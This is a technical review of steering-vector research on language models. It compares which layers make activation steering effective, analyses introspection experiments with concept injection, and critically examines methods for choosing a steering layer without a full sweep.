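Layer 27 is the last layer in Qwen, so a vector added after it can only raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. It raises the score of "To" the most and has its largest effect on the first token of the answer, probably because solutions often open with a phrase such as "To solve this". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt without steering, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from the vector.

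In Llama, the last-layer vector favours "Step" at the start of the answer, but it helps much less than the layer-30 vector. Sampled accuracy falls from 20.1% at layer 30 to 14.7% at layer 31, compared with a drop of only one percentage point from layer 29 to layer 30.

The vector at Qwen's layer 26 passes through one more layer, which makes it possible to trace its effect. That layer first runs attention and then the MLP:

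Y = X + attention(X), and Z = Y + MLP(Y),

with a normalisation before each step. Sinii and colleagues added the layer-26 vector to X as usual, to Y so that it skipped attention, or to Z so that it skipped the whole layer. Adding it to Y kept over half of the gain, so much of the effect doesn't need attention.

The rest of the gain passes through one attention head, but without changing which tokens the head attends to. An attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors, one for each earlier token. If the steering vector adds the same amount, c, to every value vector, the average rises by exactly c, because the weights sum to 1:

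Σ w(j) · (value(j) + c) = Σ w(j) · value(j) + c.

The head therefore outputs a fixed vector, whatever the text. Adding a suitable fixed vector after attention should have the same effect, and a vector trained at that point scored 38.8%, about the same as the one at layer 26. This result is better evidence than the derivation, which ignores the normalisation before attention. After passing through the MLP, the vector makes line breaks, the symbols that open code comments, and words such as "calculations" more likely, and words such as "solution" less likely.

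In Llama, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain from the vector at layer 30, but no single head accounted for the rest. Again, a vector trained after attention did as well as the original.

Adding the vector to Z also tests whether it works in a neighbouring position, and it did so only partly. In Llama, the moved vector lost much of its effect and did about as well as the last layer's own vector. In Qwen, it still helped, but less than in its original position.

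Qwen's last two layers also show that vectors can get similar scores through different mechanisms. The layer 26 vector works largely through an MLP, while the layer 27 vector works mainly by determining the first word. They score 39.6% and 38.7% with greedy decoding, but 37.5% and 30.4% with sampling.

### Do the other layers use different mechanisms?

Sinii and colleagues conclude that steering at different layers appears to work by different mechanisms, even when the resulting behaviour is the same. For layers other than the last two, their main evidence is that the shift an earlier layer's vector causes at a later layer has low cosine similarity with the later layer's own vector.

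The arriving shift and layer 19's own vector can have a low cosine and still affect the answer in the same way. Suppose only one direction at layer 19 affects the answer. If the two vectors are equally long, and each has 20% of its squared length in that direction and the rest in unrelated directions, their cosine is only 0.2, but they have the same effect by the same mechanism. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it does not directly penalize parts of a vector that have no effect on the answer.

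The similar output shifts are also weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Fernando and Guitchounts found that only a few directions persist through Llama 3.1 8B, so different changes can look similar at the output. The comparison also uses average shifts. For a vector injected at layer 0 in Qwen, a single token's shift at the output has a cosine of 0.57 with the average, so the average accounts for only about a third of its squared length. Vectors at two layers could therefore produce similar average shifts but differ in the rest of their effect on each token.

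A further experiment also supports the conclusion of Sinii and colleagues. Jacob and Turner had found in 2024 that several orthogonal vectors can produce the same behaviour, so Sinii and colleagues trained three mutually orthogonal vectors at layer 14 and did the same at layer 15. Accuracy fell with each additional vector, so the directions orthogonal to the best vector are not equally good at these layers.

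By layer 14, the shift produced by injecting a vector at layer 5 has a cosine of only 0.13 with layer 14's own vector. Yet steering at layer 5 achieves about 86% of layer 14's gain on the three larger tests. If a fixed vector in such a different direction would do much worse at layer 14, then steering at layer 5 must work partly through a different mechanism, in which the layers in between produce changes that vary with the text. This inference depends on how steeply accuracy fell in the orthogonal-vector experiment, because the layer 5 vector is itself slightly worse than the layer 14 vector.

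The results don't imply that layers 14 and 15 work differently. The shift from layer 14 has a cosine of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, and the vectors trained at the two layers have almost the same scores and similar average shifts at the output. A vector trained separately at the neighbouring layer clearly works here. It is not known whether that vector uses the same heads and MLPs, because the paper traced these routes only for the second-to-last layer.

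### Near-orthogonal vectors in other tasks

Two other studies found similar behaviour from vectors that point in different directions. In the first, *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-4B to write scientific abstracts in the style of a particular author. They made one set of vectors by taking the average activations on the author's real abstracts and subtracting the average on neutral abstracts that the model wrote for the same papers. The other set came from a separate network, which took three of the author's abstracts as input and was trained to make the steered model reproduce the author's real text.

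The two kinds of vector had cosines between −0.03 and −0.05 at layers 18 to 20, about what unrelated vectors would have. But a classifier matched the steered abstracts to the right author almost equally often, 34.5% of the time with the first kind and 35.0% with the second, a difference of one abstract in 203.

The equal scores are weaker evidence because both kinds of vector had little effect. Without steering, the classifier already identified the author 31.0% of the time, apparently from the topic, so the vectors added only seven or eight correct matches. The first kind was also injected only at layers 18 to 20, and the second at all 36. Restricting the second kind to layers 18 to 20 gave 34.0%, which removes most of the concern about this difference. Popp and colleagues note that they did not test whether the predicted vectors capture an individual author's style or just make the text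 more like human writing in general. They conclude only that good results do not require one particular direction, since a privileged direction might still exist.

In the second study, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) found larger effects but less clear differences in direction. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and steered them to mention the hint in their written reasoning. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors made in four different ways each increased how often the model mentioned the hint, by 24 to 28 percentage points on one set of questions. At least two of the four methods produced similar vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.80, so it is unsurprising that those two had similar effects.

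A better example in that study is a vector made at an early layer from a different set of questions. It also worked on the other sets but did not align with their vectors. But Nguyen and colleagues chose a separate layer for each set, so the vectors differ in both layer and training data. Either difference could explain the low alignment, so the result doesn't show that two unrelated directions work equally well at the same layer.

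## Emotion directions: the best layer to read and the best layer to steer

To avoid testing steering at every layer, researchers often train a probe at each layer and steer at the one where the probe is most accurate. The BERT results cast doubt on this shortcut, because the layers where probes read part of speech best were not the layers where removing it did the most damage. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested the shortcut directly by measuring probe accuracy and steering effect for emotion at every layer of three models that accept text, audio and images: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers), Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) and MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers).

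### The probe and the injection rule

The 375 examples were 25 texts, 25 recordings and 25 images for each of anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness. At each layer, Wang and colleagues averaged the residual stream over an example's tokens and rescaled it to keep one or two directions from dominating. They then trained a linear probe to identify the emotion in one medium and tested it on another. They compared steering with the average accuracy on text of two probes, one trained on audio and one trained on images. The audio probe reached 55.8% and the image probe 56.8%, while guessing would give 20%.

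This score measures whether emotion in text lies along the same directions as emotion in sound and pictures. A layer could represent the emotion of a text clearly and still score badly if it represents the emotion of a voice differently. Researchers who choose an injection layer by probing usually train and test on the same kind of input, so their probe curve could have a different shape.

The steering vector at each layer is a difference in means between emotional and neutral examples. Wang and colleagues removed its components along the layer's two dominant directions, then scaled the rest to a fixed relative strength (12% at every layer in the main experiments). The model then continued neutral prompts, and a separate emotion classifier scored the text. The steering effect is the rise in the classifier's average probability for the target emotion. Wang and colleagues also injected random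 vectors of the same length as a control.

### The sweep in Qwen2.5-Omni

Wang and colleagues steered each of the 28 layers alone, with 20 prompts and five random seeds for each emotion and strength. At a relative strength of 12%, joy rose most at layer 18 (+0.194), anger at layer 17 (+0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (+0.040). The effect was close to zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. Probe accuracy rose with depth and was highest at layer 27, the last layer.

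The peak for joy is well above the noise, but the peaks for anger and sadness may not be. A smaller test at layer 18, with 30 prompts, had a 95% interval of about ±0.16, which implies a standard error of about 0.04 for the 100 responses in the sweep. If scores for the other emotions vary as much as scores for joy, the anger peak is less than two standard errors above zero and the sadness peak about one. Each is also the highest of 28 values, which makes it more likely to be high by chance. Scores for anger and sadness may vary less than scores for joy. However, when GPT-5.5 scored texts from a larger test that steered four layers at once, its scores rose clearly for joy (+0.246) but hardly at all for anger (+0.024) or sadness (+0.023). Its scores for anger also agreed poorly with the classifier's.

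By the same estimate, two neighbouring layers would have to differ by about 0.12 for the sweep to separate them reliably, or somewhat less because they are tested on the same prompts. The peak of the combined curve for the three emotions also moves from layer 18 at a relative strength of 8% to layer 20 at 12%, and a later analysis in the paper puts it at layer 19. The most natural interpretation is that a band of layers has similar effects.

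Raj selected layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which is consistent with that band, and Qwen2.5-Omni's language component comes from the same model family. Raj used two-option questions, while Wang and colleagues scored free text, so the band in this family does not seem to depend on one test format.

### How far apart the two peaks are

Before running the comparison, Wang and colleagues decided to count reading and steering as separate if either the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. The correlation was 0.45 at a relative strength of 12% and 0.36 at 8%, too high to meet the first criterion. The peaks were seven and nine layers apart, which met the second, and they made the distance between peaks their main criterion for the other models.

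The distance between peaks is a weak test, because two peaks placed at random among 28 layers would be at least five apart about 70% of the time. The distance also doesn't show how flat the curves are, and the probe curve is nearly flat from layer 20 onward. The probe reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, so the last seven layers added less than three percentage points. That gain is smaller than the standard error, which is about 4.4 points for an accuracy near 56% on 125 test texts. Emotion was therefore about as readable at layer 20, the steering peak, as at layer 27.

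Such plateaus are common. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) probed Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for truthfulness and sentiment, and found that accuracy varied little from three-eighths of the depth upward. When many layers are about equally readable, the single best one is a poor guide to where to steer. The gap between the best layer to read and the best layer to steer also depends on the task. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) steered speech models along directions for speakers' gender and age. For gender in one model, the probe was best at layer index 9 and steering at 23, with practically no correlation between the two curves. For age in another model, the probe was best at 13 and steering at 12, with a correlation of 0.64.

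The better evidence that the best layer to read differs from the best layer to steer in Qwen2.5-Omni comes from the end of the network, where the probe is most accurate and steering has no effect. High probe accuracy is therefore not enough to make a layer a good place to steer. The same can happen at earlier layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered with a probe's weights at layer 9, which was chosen for its probe accuracy, but the effect faded within a few layers and the output didn't change.

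### Where the factor of 26 comes from

Wang and colleagues report that steering in the right region is about 26 times stronger than steering at the probe's best layer. The figure comes from a test on joy in Qwen2.5-Omni, with 30 prompts and a relative strength of 12% at each steered layer:

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
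| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The value in the first row (0.549) is 26 times the value in the last (0.021), but the first row has four injections and the last has one, so the rows differ in the number of layers and the total push as well as the position. When only one layer is used, the value for layer 18 is about seven times the value for layer 27, and the interval for layer 18 includes zero.

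Wang and colleagues argue that position drives the gap, because moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 already multiplies the effect by seven. But that move adds only 0.131 to the effect, while steering the three extra layers adds 0.397, three-quarters of the total difference. Ratios are also unreliable when the smaller number can't be distinguished from zero. Subtracting the random-vector results first raises the factor of 26 to more than 300.

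The 28-layer sweep is better evidence that position matters, because it steers one layer at a time and uses more responses. The effect is +0.194 at layer 18 and almost zero at layer 27. But the sweep used only two strengths, so it didn't tune the strength for each layer. It also made a new vector at each layer, so the failure at layer 27 could be due to either the injection site or the vector. The random-vector control shows only that the layer-27 joy vector works no better there than an arbitrary one. Injecting the layer-18 vector at layer 27, and vice versa, would separate the two explanations.

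### The peaks in the other two models

The figures in brackets are depths, from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last:

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering | Distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | 0.36 |

All three models pass the distance criterion and fail the correlation criterion. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the steering peaks lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of the depth, while the probe peaks are scattered across most of the network, and they call the steering band an architectural invariant. Three models are not many for such a claim, since three depths drawn at random would fall within a band that narrow about one time in six. In a 32-layer model, the band is about eight layers wide.

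One of the three is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues repeated the joint joy injection in the other two models, at four layers spread over similar depths. It raised joy by 0.415 in Phi-4 but by only 0.022 in MiniCPM (interval −0.064 to +0.122), although the four layers included layer 18, next to the supposed best layer, 19. MiniCPM probably hardly responds to this joy vector at any layer, and its peak is probably the top of a nearly flat curve or comes from another emotion. Layer 19 may instead steer well while layer 18 does not, which would be a striking case of a privileged layer. Wang and colleagues treat MiniCPM as a boundary case but still count its steering peak as support for the band.

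The band of layers where steering works also depends on which tokens receive the vector. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, steered LLaVA-Next, a model that describes images, with vectors for what an image shows, such as pizza. They made 50 vectors, each the difference in means between two classes of image, and added them only at the image tokens. Steering worked best in early to middle layers and weakened with depth. They then set the residual stream at the image tokens to zero, one layer at a time. After layer 12 this hardly affected the coherence of the descriptions, so by then the model had already moved the information it uses for them from the image tokens to the text tokens. A vector added to the image tokens after that layer therefore has little effect on the description.

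### Readable but not yet committed

Steering works best in the middle of a network, even though a probe can read the emotion until the end. To explain this, Wang and colleagues propose that steering needs a layer where the model already represents the emotion in a usable form but has not yet settled on its next token.

Their evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which tokens rank highest there. They ran 30 prompts for each of joy, anger and sadness and tracked the rank of the emotion's name among all tokens. Its median rank was around 10,000 up to layer 22, then jumped to the top two at layer 23. That gives the order they propose, in which steering works best at layer 19, the probe levels off at layer 20 and the word appears at layer 23.

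The first two steps are too close together for their order to mean much, since the steering peak is at layer 18, 19 or 20 depending on the analysis. One prediction made in advance was that the steering peak would be within four layers of where the word appears. This holds if the peak is at layer 19, which is exactly four layers away, but fails if it is at layer 18. The logit lens also tracks the emotion's name, but a text can be joyful without containing the word "joy".

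They also wrote the explanation as a formula. If p(ℓ) is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ and N is the number of the last layer, then

steering effect ∝ max(0, p(ℓ) − θ) × max(0, N − ℓ − τ).

The first factor requires the emotion to be readable above a threshold θ, and the second requires more than τ layers to remain. Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model by searching for values that predicted its steering peak. The results were:

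| Model | θ | τ | Predicted peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The close fits in the first two rows are weak support for the formula, because it has two adjustable numbers for each peak. In Phi-4, a τ of 14 makes the second factor zero from layer 17 onwards, so the fitted formula rules out the second half of the network. The nine-layer error in MiniCPM is more informative. Beyond the probe's best layer, the first factor can't rise any further and the second keeps falling, so no choice of θ and τ can put the steering peak later than the probe peak. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third, model-specific factor sets the earliest layer at which steering can work. MiniCPM may also have no real steering peak to explain, given the failed joint injection.

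In other models, steering at a late layer can still work. The last-layer vector in Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised accuracy, mostly by changing the first word of the answer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the logit lens could not read the answers in Gemma 2 2B until layers 18 to 24, yet the vector that made the model place Big Ben in Paris worked at layer 22. The idea that steering has to happen before the model's choice of word is fixed may fit the emotion of a whole passage better than the choice of a single token.

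### Concept injection in Claude

A layer profile can also change when the vectors stay the same but the question put to the model changes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reports this in experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording Claude's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for 100 other words. Lindsey then added each vector to the model's activations at the layer it came from.

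In the first experiment, Claude was told that a researcher might inject a "thought" and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial succeeded if Claude reported an injection before mentioning the injected word, and then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. At later layers, it sometimes mentioned the word without first recognising an injection.

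In the second experiment, the vector was injected over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, and Claude was asked which word came to mind. In a separate prompt, Claude had to repeat the sentence, to check that the vector had not overwritten it. The best layer was again the one two-thirds of the way through the model.

In the third experiment, Lindsey prefilled Claude's reply to the sentence with an unrelated word, then asked Claude whether it had meant to say that word. Claude normally called the word an accident, but it more often accepted the word as its own when Lindsey had injected the word's vector over the sentence. The injection worked best slightly past halfway through the network. It was not effective at the two-thirds layer, which had been best in the other two experiments.

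The second and third experiments injected the same vectors over the same sentences, so differences in vector quality between layers can't explain why the best layer changed. Lindsey infers that the different forms of self-report use different mechanisms, and that the first two may share one. The inference that they share one is weaker, because two separate mechanisms could easily be sensitive to the same layer. Lindsey also tested only roughly evenly spaced layers, which left out the layers next to the peak. Each combination of layer and strength had 50 trials, so a success rate of 20% has a standard error of nearly 6 points.

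### Detecting and naming in open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 words in two large open models. They tested every fifth layer from 20 to 90 in Qwen3-235B and every tenth in Llama 3.1 405B. In Qwen, reports of an injection were most common at layer 30 (53.9%), but correct naming of the injected word was most common at layer 70 (13.9%). In Llama, both were most common at layer 30 (31.7% and 12.9%).

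Qwen's peak for naming, at layer 70, describes an unusual subset of answers. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of these rates, and coherence dropped sharply when they injected at layers 65 to 75. For detection, Qwen answered "yes" at many layers as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At layer 30, it reported its own injection more often than it answered "yes" in this and other controls, so a bias towards "yes" does not account for all of those reports.

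A further experiment suggests why injecting the vector at later layers can make Qwen better at naming the injected word. When Lederman and Mahowald injected the vector only while Qwen read the prompt, and not while it wrote the answer, Qwen detected the injection almost as often as before. It mentioned the injected word clearly less often for layers 50 to 90, but not for layers 20 to 40. Much of the correct naming at late layers therefore comes from the vector pushing the word into the answer as Qwen writes it.

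*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) shows that a profile can depend on whether it is measured at the output or at earlier layers. The researchers injected vectors at layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model during the first turn of a conversation, removed them, and asked about the injection in the second turn. With the logit lens, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. With a plain prompt, the model's final answer was almost always "no". This also bears on Wang and colleagues' explanation, because the token that leads in the logit lens is not necessarily the one the model will output.

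Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, varied the layer at which they injected representations of 500 words into Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The model detected injections most often in the middle layers. To measure separately how often it named the injected word, they began its answer with a statement that it had detected an injected thought and let it fill in the word. It then named the word more often as the injection moved towards the late layers. Injecting at layer 37 most often led the model to both detect the injection and name the word.

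To find the mechanism, they injected at layer 29 or layer 37 and replaced the output of each later MLP in turn with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP reduced detection the most in both cases, from 39.0% to 24.2% for injections at layer 37. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output into a run without an injection. Injections at layers 29 and 37 therefore work partly through the same MLP. Layer 45 seems to be special in this model as a step that processes the injected vector, and researchers can reach it by injecting at more than one earlier layer.

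## Choosing a layer without a sweep: predictors compared with random choice

Probe accuracy is one of several scores that researchers use to choose an injection layer without steering at every layer. Most of the other scores need only the activations used to build the steering vector, so they save a lot of computing. They also give indirect evidence about how much the layer matters. If steering works well at layer 14, which a score selected, but almost as well at a randomly chosen layer, the success is little evidence that layer 14 is special.

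When the selected layer performs about as well as a random one, the layers may all work about equally well, or the score may be bad at finding the good ones. To tell which is true, we need the result at the best layer in a full sweep.

### Four ways to score a layer

The discriminability index, d′, measures how cleanly the examples with and without a behaviour separate along the steering vector. Braun and others introduced it to predict which datasets would steer well, and Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use it to choose layers. They first give each activation a position on the line through the two averages:

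κ = 2(a − μ)·v / ‖v‖²,

where v is the difference in means and μ is the midpoint. This puts the average at +1 for examples with the behaviour and at −1 for the others. Then

d′ = |mean κ with − mean κ without| / √(average of the two variances).

The numerator is always 2, so d′ is 2 divided by the typical spread within each set. A spread of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1.

LayerNavigator, a method that Sun and others published in 2025, adds a measure of separability to a measure of consistency. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, give its score as

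S = D + C,

where D is the variance between the two averages along the steering vector, divided by the total variance along it. C is the average cosine between the steering vector and each pair's displacement, which is the activation with the behaviour minus its partner without it. On the same activations, and with equally many examples in each set, D = d′²/(d′² + 4). D and d′ therefore rank layers in the same order, although LayerNavigator first standardises every coordinate, which can change the order.

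TopoSteer, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, treats each pair's displacement as a point and joins all the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines, called a minimum spanning tree. The score is the total length of the lines:

L = sum of the edge lengths in the tree.

The method selects the layer with the longest tree, so a layer ranks higher when its displacements differ more from one another. Shifting all the points by the same amount doesn't change the tree's length, so the average displacement, which is the steering vector, affects L only indirectly, through the standardisation.

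An invented dataset shows how the scores can conflict. It has three pairs of examples, and each activation is a single number, its position along the steering vector:

| | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| With the behaviour | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 10, 18 |
| Without it | −3, −4, −5 | −2, −10, −18 |
| Length of the steering vector | 8 | 20 |
| κ with the behaviour | 0.75, 1, 1.25 | 0.2, 1, 1.8 |
| Variance of κ in each set | 0.042 | 0.427 |
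| d′ | 2/√0.042 ≈ **9.8** | 2/√0.427 ≈ 3.1 |
| LayerNavigator | 0.96 + 1 = **1.96** | 0.70 + 1 = 1.70 |
| Displacements | 6, 8, 10 | 4, 20, 36 |
| TopoSteer | 4/4.08 ≈ 0.98 | 32/11.94 ≈ **2.68** |

(On a line, the tree's length is the distance from the smallest displacement to the largest. The last row divides it by the standard deviation of all six activations.)

Layer 12 scores better than layer 20 on d′ and LayerNavigator, but worse on TopoSteer. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, in general, L rises and D falls when the two averages stay fixed and the examples spread out around them.

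These three scores, like probe accuracy, don't depend on what later layers do with an injected vector. They measure how good a layer is as a source of vectors, and researchers then use them to choose where to inject.

The Linear Accessibility Profile, from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, starts from the model's output instead. Its main measure uses the logit lens:

A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer ℓ ranks the correct next token first.

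The profile also includes two diagnostics. The first is the accuracy gained when a small neural network corrects the activations before the logit lens decodes them. A gain shows that the information is present in a form the output step cannot yet use. The second is how strongly a small random change at that layer disturbs the output. The chosen layer is the one with the highest A. This method works only when the answer is a single known token.

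### How close d′ comes to the best layer

Hundia and colleagues tested d′ on five of the behaviours from the original CAA study, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. At each of the 22 layers from 10 to 31, they made a vector from 300 two-option questions and tried five strengths between 1 and 10. They chose the strength on 50 other questions and measured accuracy on another 50, counting the answer that shows the behaviour as correct. A full sweep takes 110 steered runs per behaviour, while testing only the layer with the highest d′ takes five.

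They express the result as a share of the gain that the best layer achieves:

share = (accuracy at selected layer − unsteered) / (accuracy at best layer − unsteered).

The median share was 83% for the layer with the highest d′, and 97% for whichever of the three layers with the highest d′ did best on the validation questions.

The individual results vary much more than the medians suggest. Of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the top layer matched the best layer in five and recovered less than two-thirds of the gain in another five. For hallucination in Gemma, accuracy rose from 0.32 to 0.72 at the top layer and to 0.96 at the best layer, a difference of 12 questions out of 50. In Llama, it rose from 0.36 to 0.48 at the top layer and to 0.80 at the best. For sycophancy in Llama, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.82 at the top layer, but the best layer reached 0.88, a difference of only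 three questions between the two layers.

Choosing the layer by d′ worked worst for hallucination, even though its peak d′ (between about 5 and 10) was among the highest of the behaviours. For survival instinct and sycophancy, d′ never exceeded 2.5, but the selected layer always scored within three questions of the best one. A high d′ therefore shows that a layer has a good vector, but not that it is the best place to inject that vector.

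The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen layers, so it is unclear how much of the 83% is due to d′. The figure for three layers is especially easy to overrate. If only eight of the 22 layers worked well, one random layer would be among them 36% of the time, but three random layers would include at least one of them 76% of the time.

Hundia and colleagues also scored free text, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 32 test prompts per behaviour. They gave the model opposite instructions, such as to show sycophancy and to avoid it, and made vectors from three kinds of activation:

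| Activations used for the vector | Median share, highest d′ | Median share, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The effect of layer choice depended on which activations the steering vectors were computed from. For hallucination in Llama, vectors averaged over the response scored 0.98 at the layer with the highest d′, equal to the score at the best layer. Vectors from the last prompt token scored 0.44 at their highest-d′ layer and 0.97 at their best. The model, behaviour and judge were the same for both, so even a large gap between two layers may be due more to the vectors than to the layers.

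### TopoSteer and the random baseline

Nguyen and colleagues did include random layers. They steered five models on six traits, such as conscientiousness and a wish to build alliances, using questions answered "Yes" or "No". They made each vector from about 700 pairs and tested it on 100 questions. The table gives the average percentage probability of the target answer when they steered one layer. The last column shows a variant of TopoSteer that first scales every displacement to the same length, so only the directions count.

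| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | D alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

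In Llama 8B, steering at a random layer gets about 42% of TopoSteer's gain (2.4 of 5.8 points). In Qwen 7B, all the results, including the unsteered model's, fall within 0.7 points of each other. This mainly shows that these vectors had almost no effect at any of the chosen layers, rather than that there is a plateau of layers that steer equally well.

According to the paper's appendix, Nguyen and colleagues drew the random layer from the middle third of the network with one fixed seed, and they report no averaging over repeated draws. This makes the random baseline weak, because each figure in the column averages six traits but only one layer per trait. Limiting the draw to the middle third is sensible because it makes the baseline harder to beat, but the gap to the selected layer then understates how much depth matters across the whole network.

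One lucky draw can also change the result. These are the separate traits in Llama 8B:

| Trait | Unsteered | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 82.1 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| Religion | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Self-improvement | 74.2 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 80.1 |
| Self-awareness | 81.9 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 89.2 |
| Alliance building | 81.2 | 89.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
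| Impact maximisation | 77.5 | 77.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

For three of the six traits, steering at the random layer had almost no effect. More than half of the random layers' total gain came from alliance building, where the randomly chosen layer happened to beat TopoSteer by over six points and LayerNavigator by nearly eight. These differences between traits, which the average of 80.0 hides, show that in this model the layers within the middle third are not interchangeable, at least at the single strength that Nguyen and colleagues used, and that the selectors sometimes miss a much better layer.

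The draw was also unlucky in Qwen 3B. The seed picked layer 12, the first layer of the middle third (layers 12 to 23), for three of the six traits. Steering there changed the score by at most 0.3 points.

### Layers 22 and 23 in Qwen 3B

For Qwen 3B, Nguyen and colleagues also list the layers that each method selected. Different methods often landed on adjacent layers, so matching the list to the scores gives a direct comparison of neighbours, with a vector re-made at each layer and the same coefficient:

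| Trait | Unsteered | Layer 22 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | 62.6 | 59.2 to 59.4 | 65.1 |
| Alliance building | 75.4 | 74.4 | 78.4 |
| Impact maximisation | 60.5 | 55.9 to 56.3 | 62.0 |

For all three traits scored at both layers, steering at layer 22 made the target answer less likely than without steering, while steering at layer 23 made it more likely. The two layers' scores differ by four to six points. Where two methods selected the same layer for the same trait, their scores differ by less than half a point, so the gap between layers is not noise from repeating a run. Among the traits scored at only one of these layers, steering at layer 22 lowered the score for religion, while steering at layer 23 raised it for conscientiousness and slightly lowered it for self-awareness.

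This step is sharper than one would expect from the residual-stream argument, and it resembles the dip at layers 23 and 24 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But it doesn't yet show that layer 23 is special. Nguyen and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 everywhere and did not rescale the vectors, so the steering may have been much stronger at one layer than at the other. Most of the layer-22 scores also moved towards 50%, which is what a model would score on balanced questions if it gave the same answer every time. A vector that is too strong could cause this, in which case a smaller coefficient at layer 22 might close the gap.

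### Cases where the middle layer does nothing

The clearest evidence that the choice of layer decides whether steering works comes from single facts. In Gemma 2 2B, the Big Ben vector worked at layer 22, where A was 0.20, and did nothing at the middle layer, 13, where A was zero. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports the same contrast in OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers. Steering at layer 13 (A = 0.60) made the model name Paris as the capital of England, and steering at layer 8 (A = 0) had no effect.

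These pairs are nine and five layers apart, so they don't tell us about neighbours. A separate test in the paper comes closer. For five kinds of prompt, such as sums and sequences of weekdays, it steered Gemma 2 2B at all 26 layers to find the best one. It then compared two versions of the logit lens as ways of choosing the layer. Where they missed, the effect at the layer they chose shows how quickly steering weakens away from the peak:

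| Kind of prompt | Best layer | Layer chosen instead | Effect, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes (opposites, plurals) | 23 | 24 | 99.7% |
| Word changes (opposites, plurals) | 23 | 22 | 88% |
| Sequences | 24 | 21 | 47% |
| Analogies | 24 | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 25 | −2% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% |

Immediate neighbours retained most of the effect, while layers two or three steps away usually lost more than half of it. Layer 25 is the last in this model, so the two failures there may have a different cause. The vectors for word changes and analogies came from only four and three prompts with the target answer, respectively, so those rows are less reliable. Still, the effective layers form a narrow band, and no single layer is indispensable.

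The best layers for all five kinds of prompt were between 22 and 24. Always steering this model at layer 23 would probably have worked well without a predictor, so a random late layer would be a fairer baseline for A than the middle layer. Both A and the steering effect rise with depth, which explains some of their agreement. After allowing for depth, they still had a correlation of 0.51 across the five kinds of prompt, so A adds some information beyond depth.

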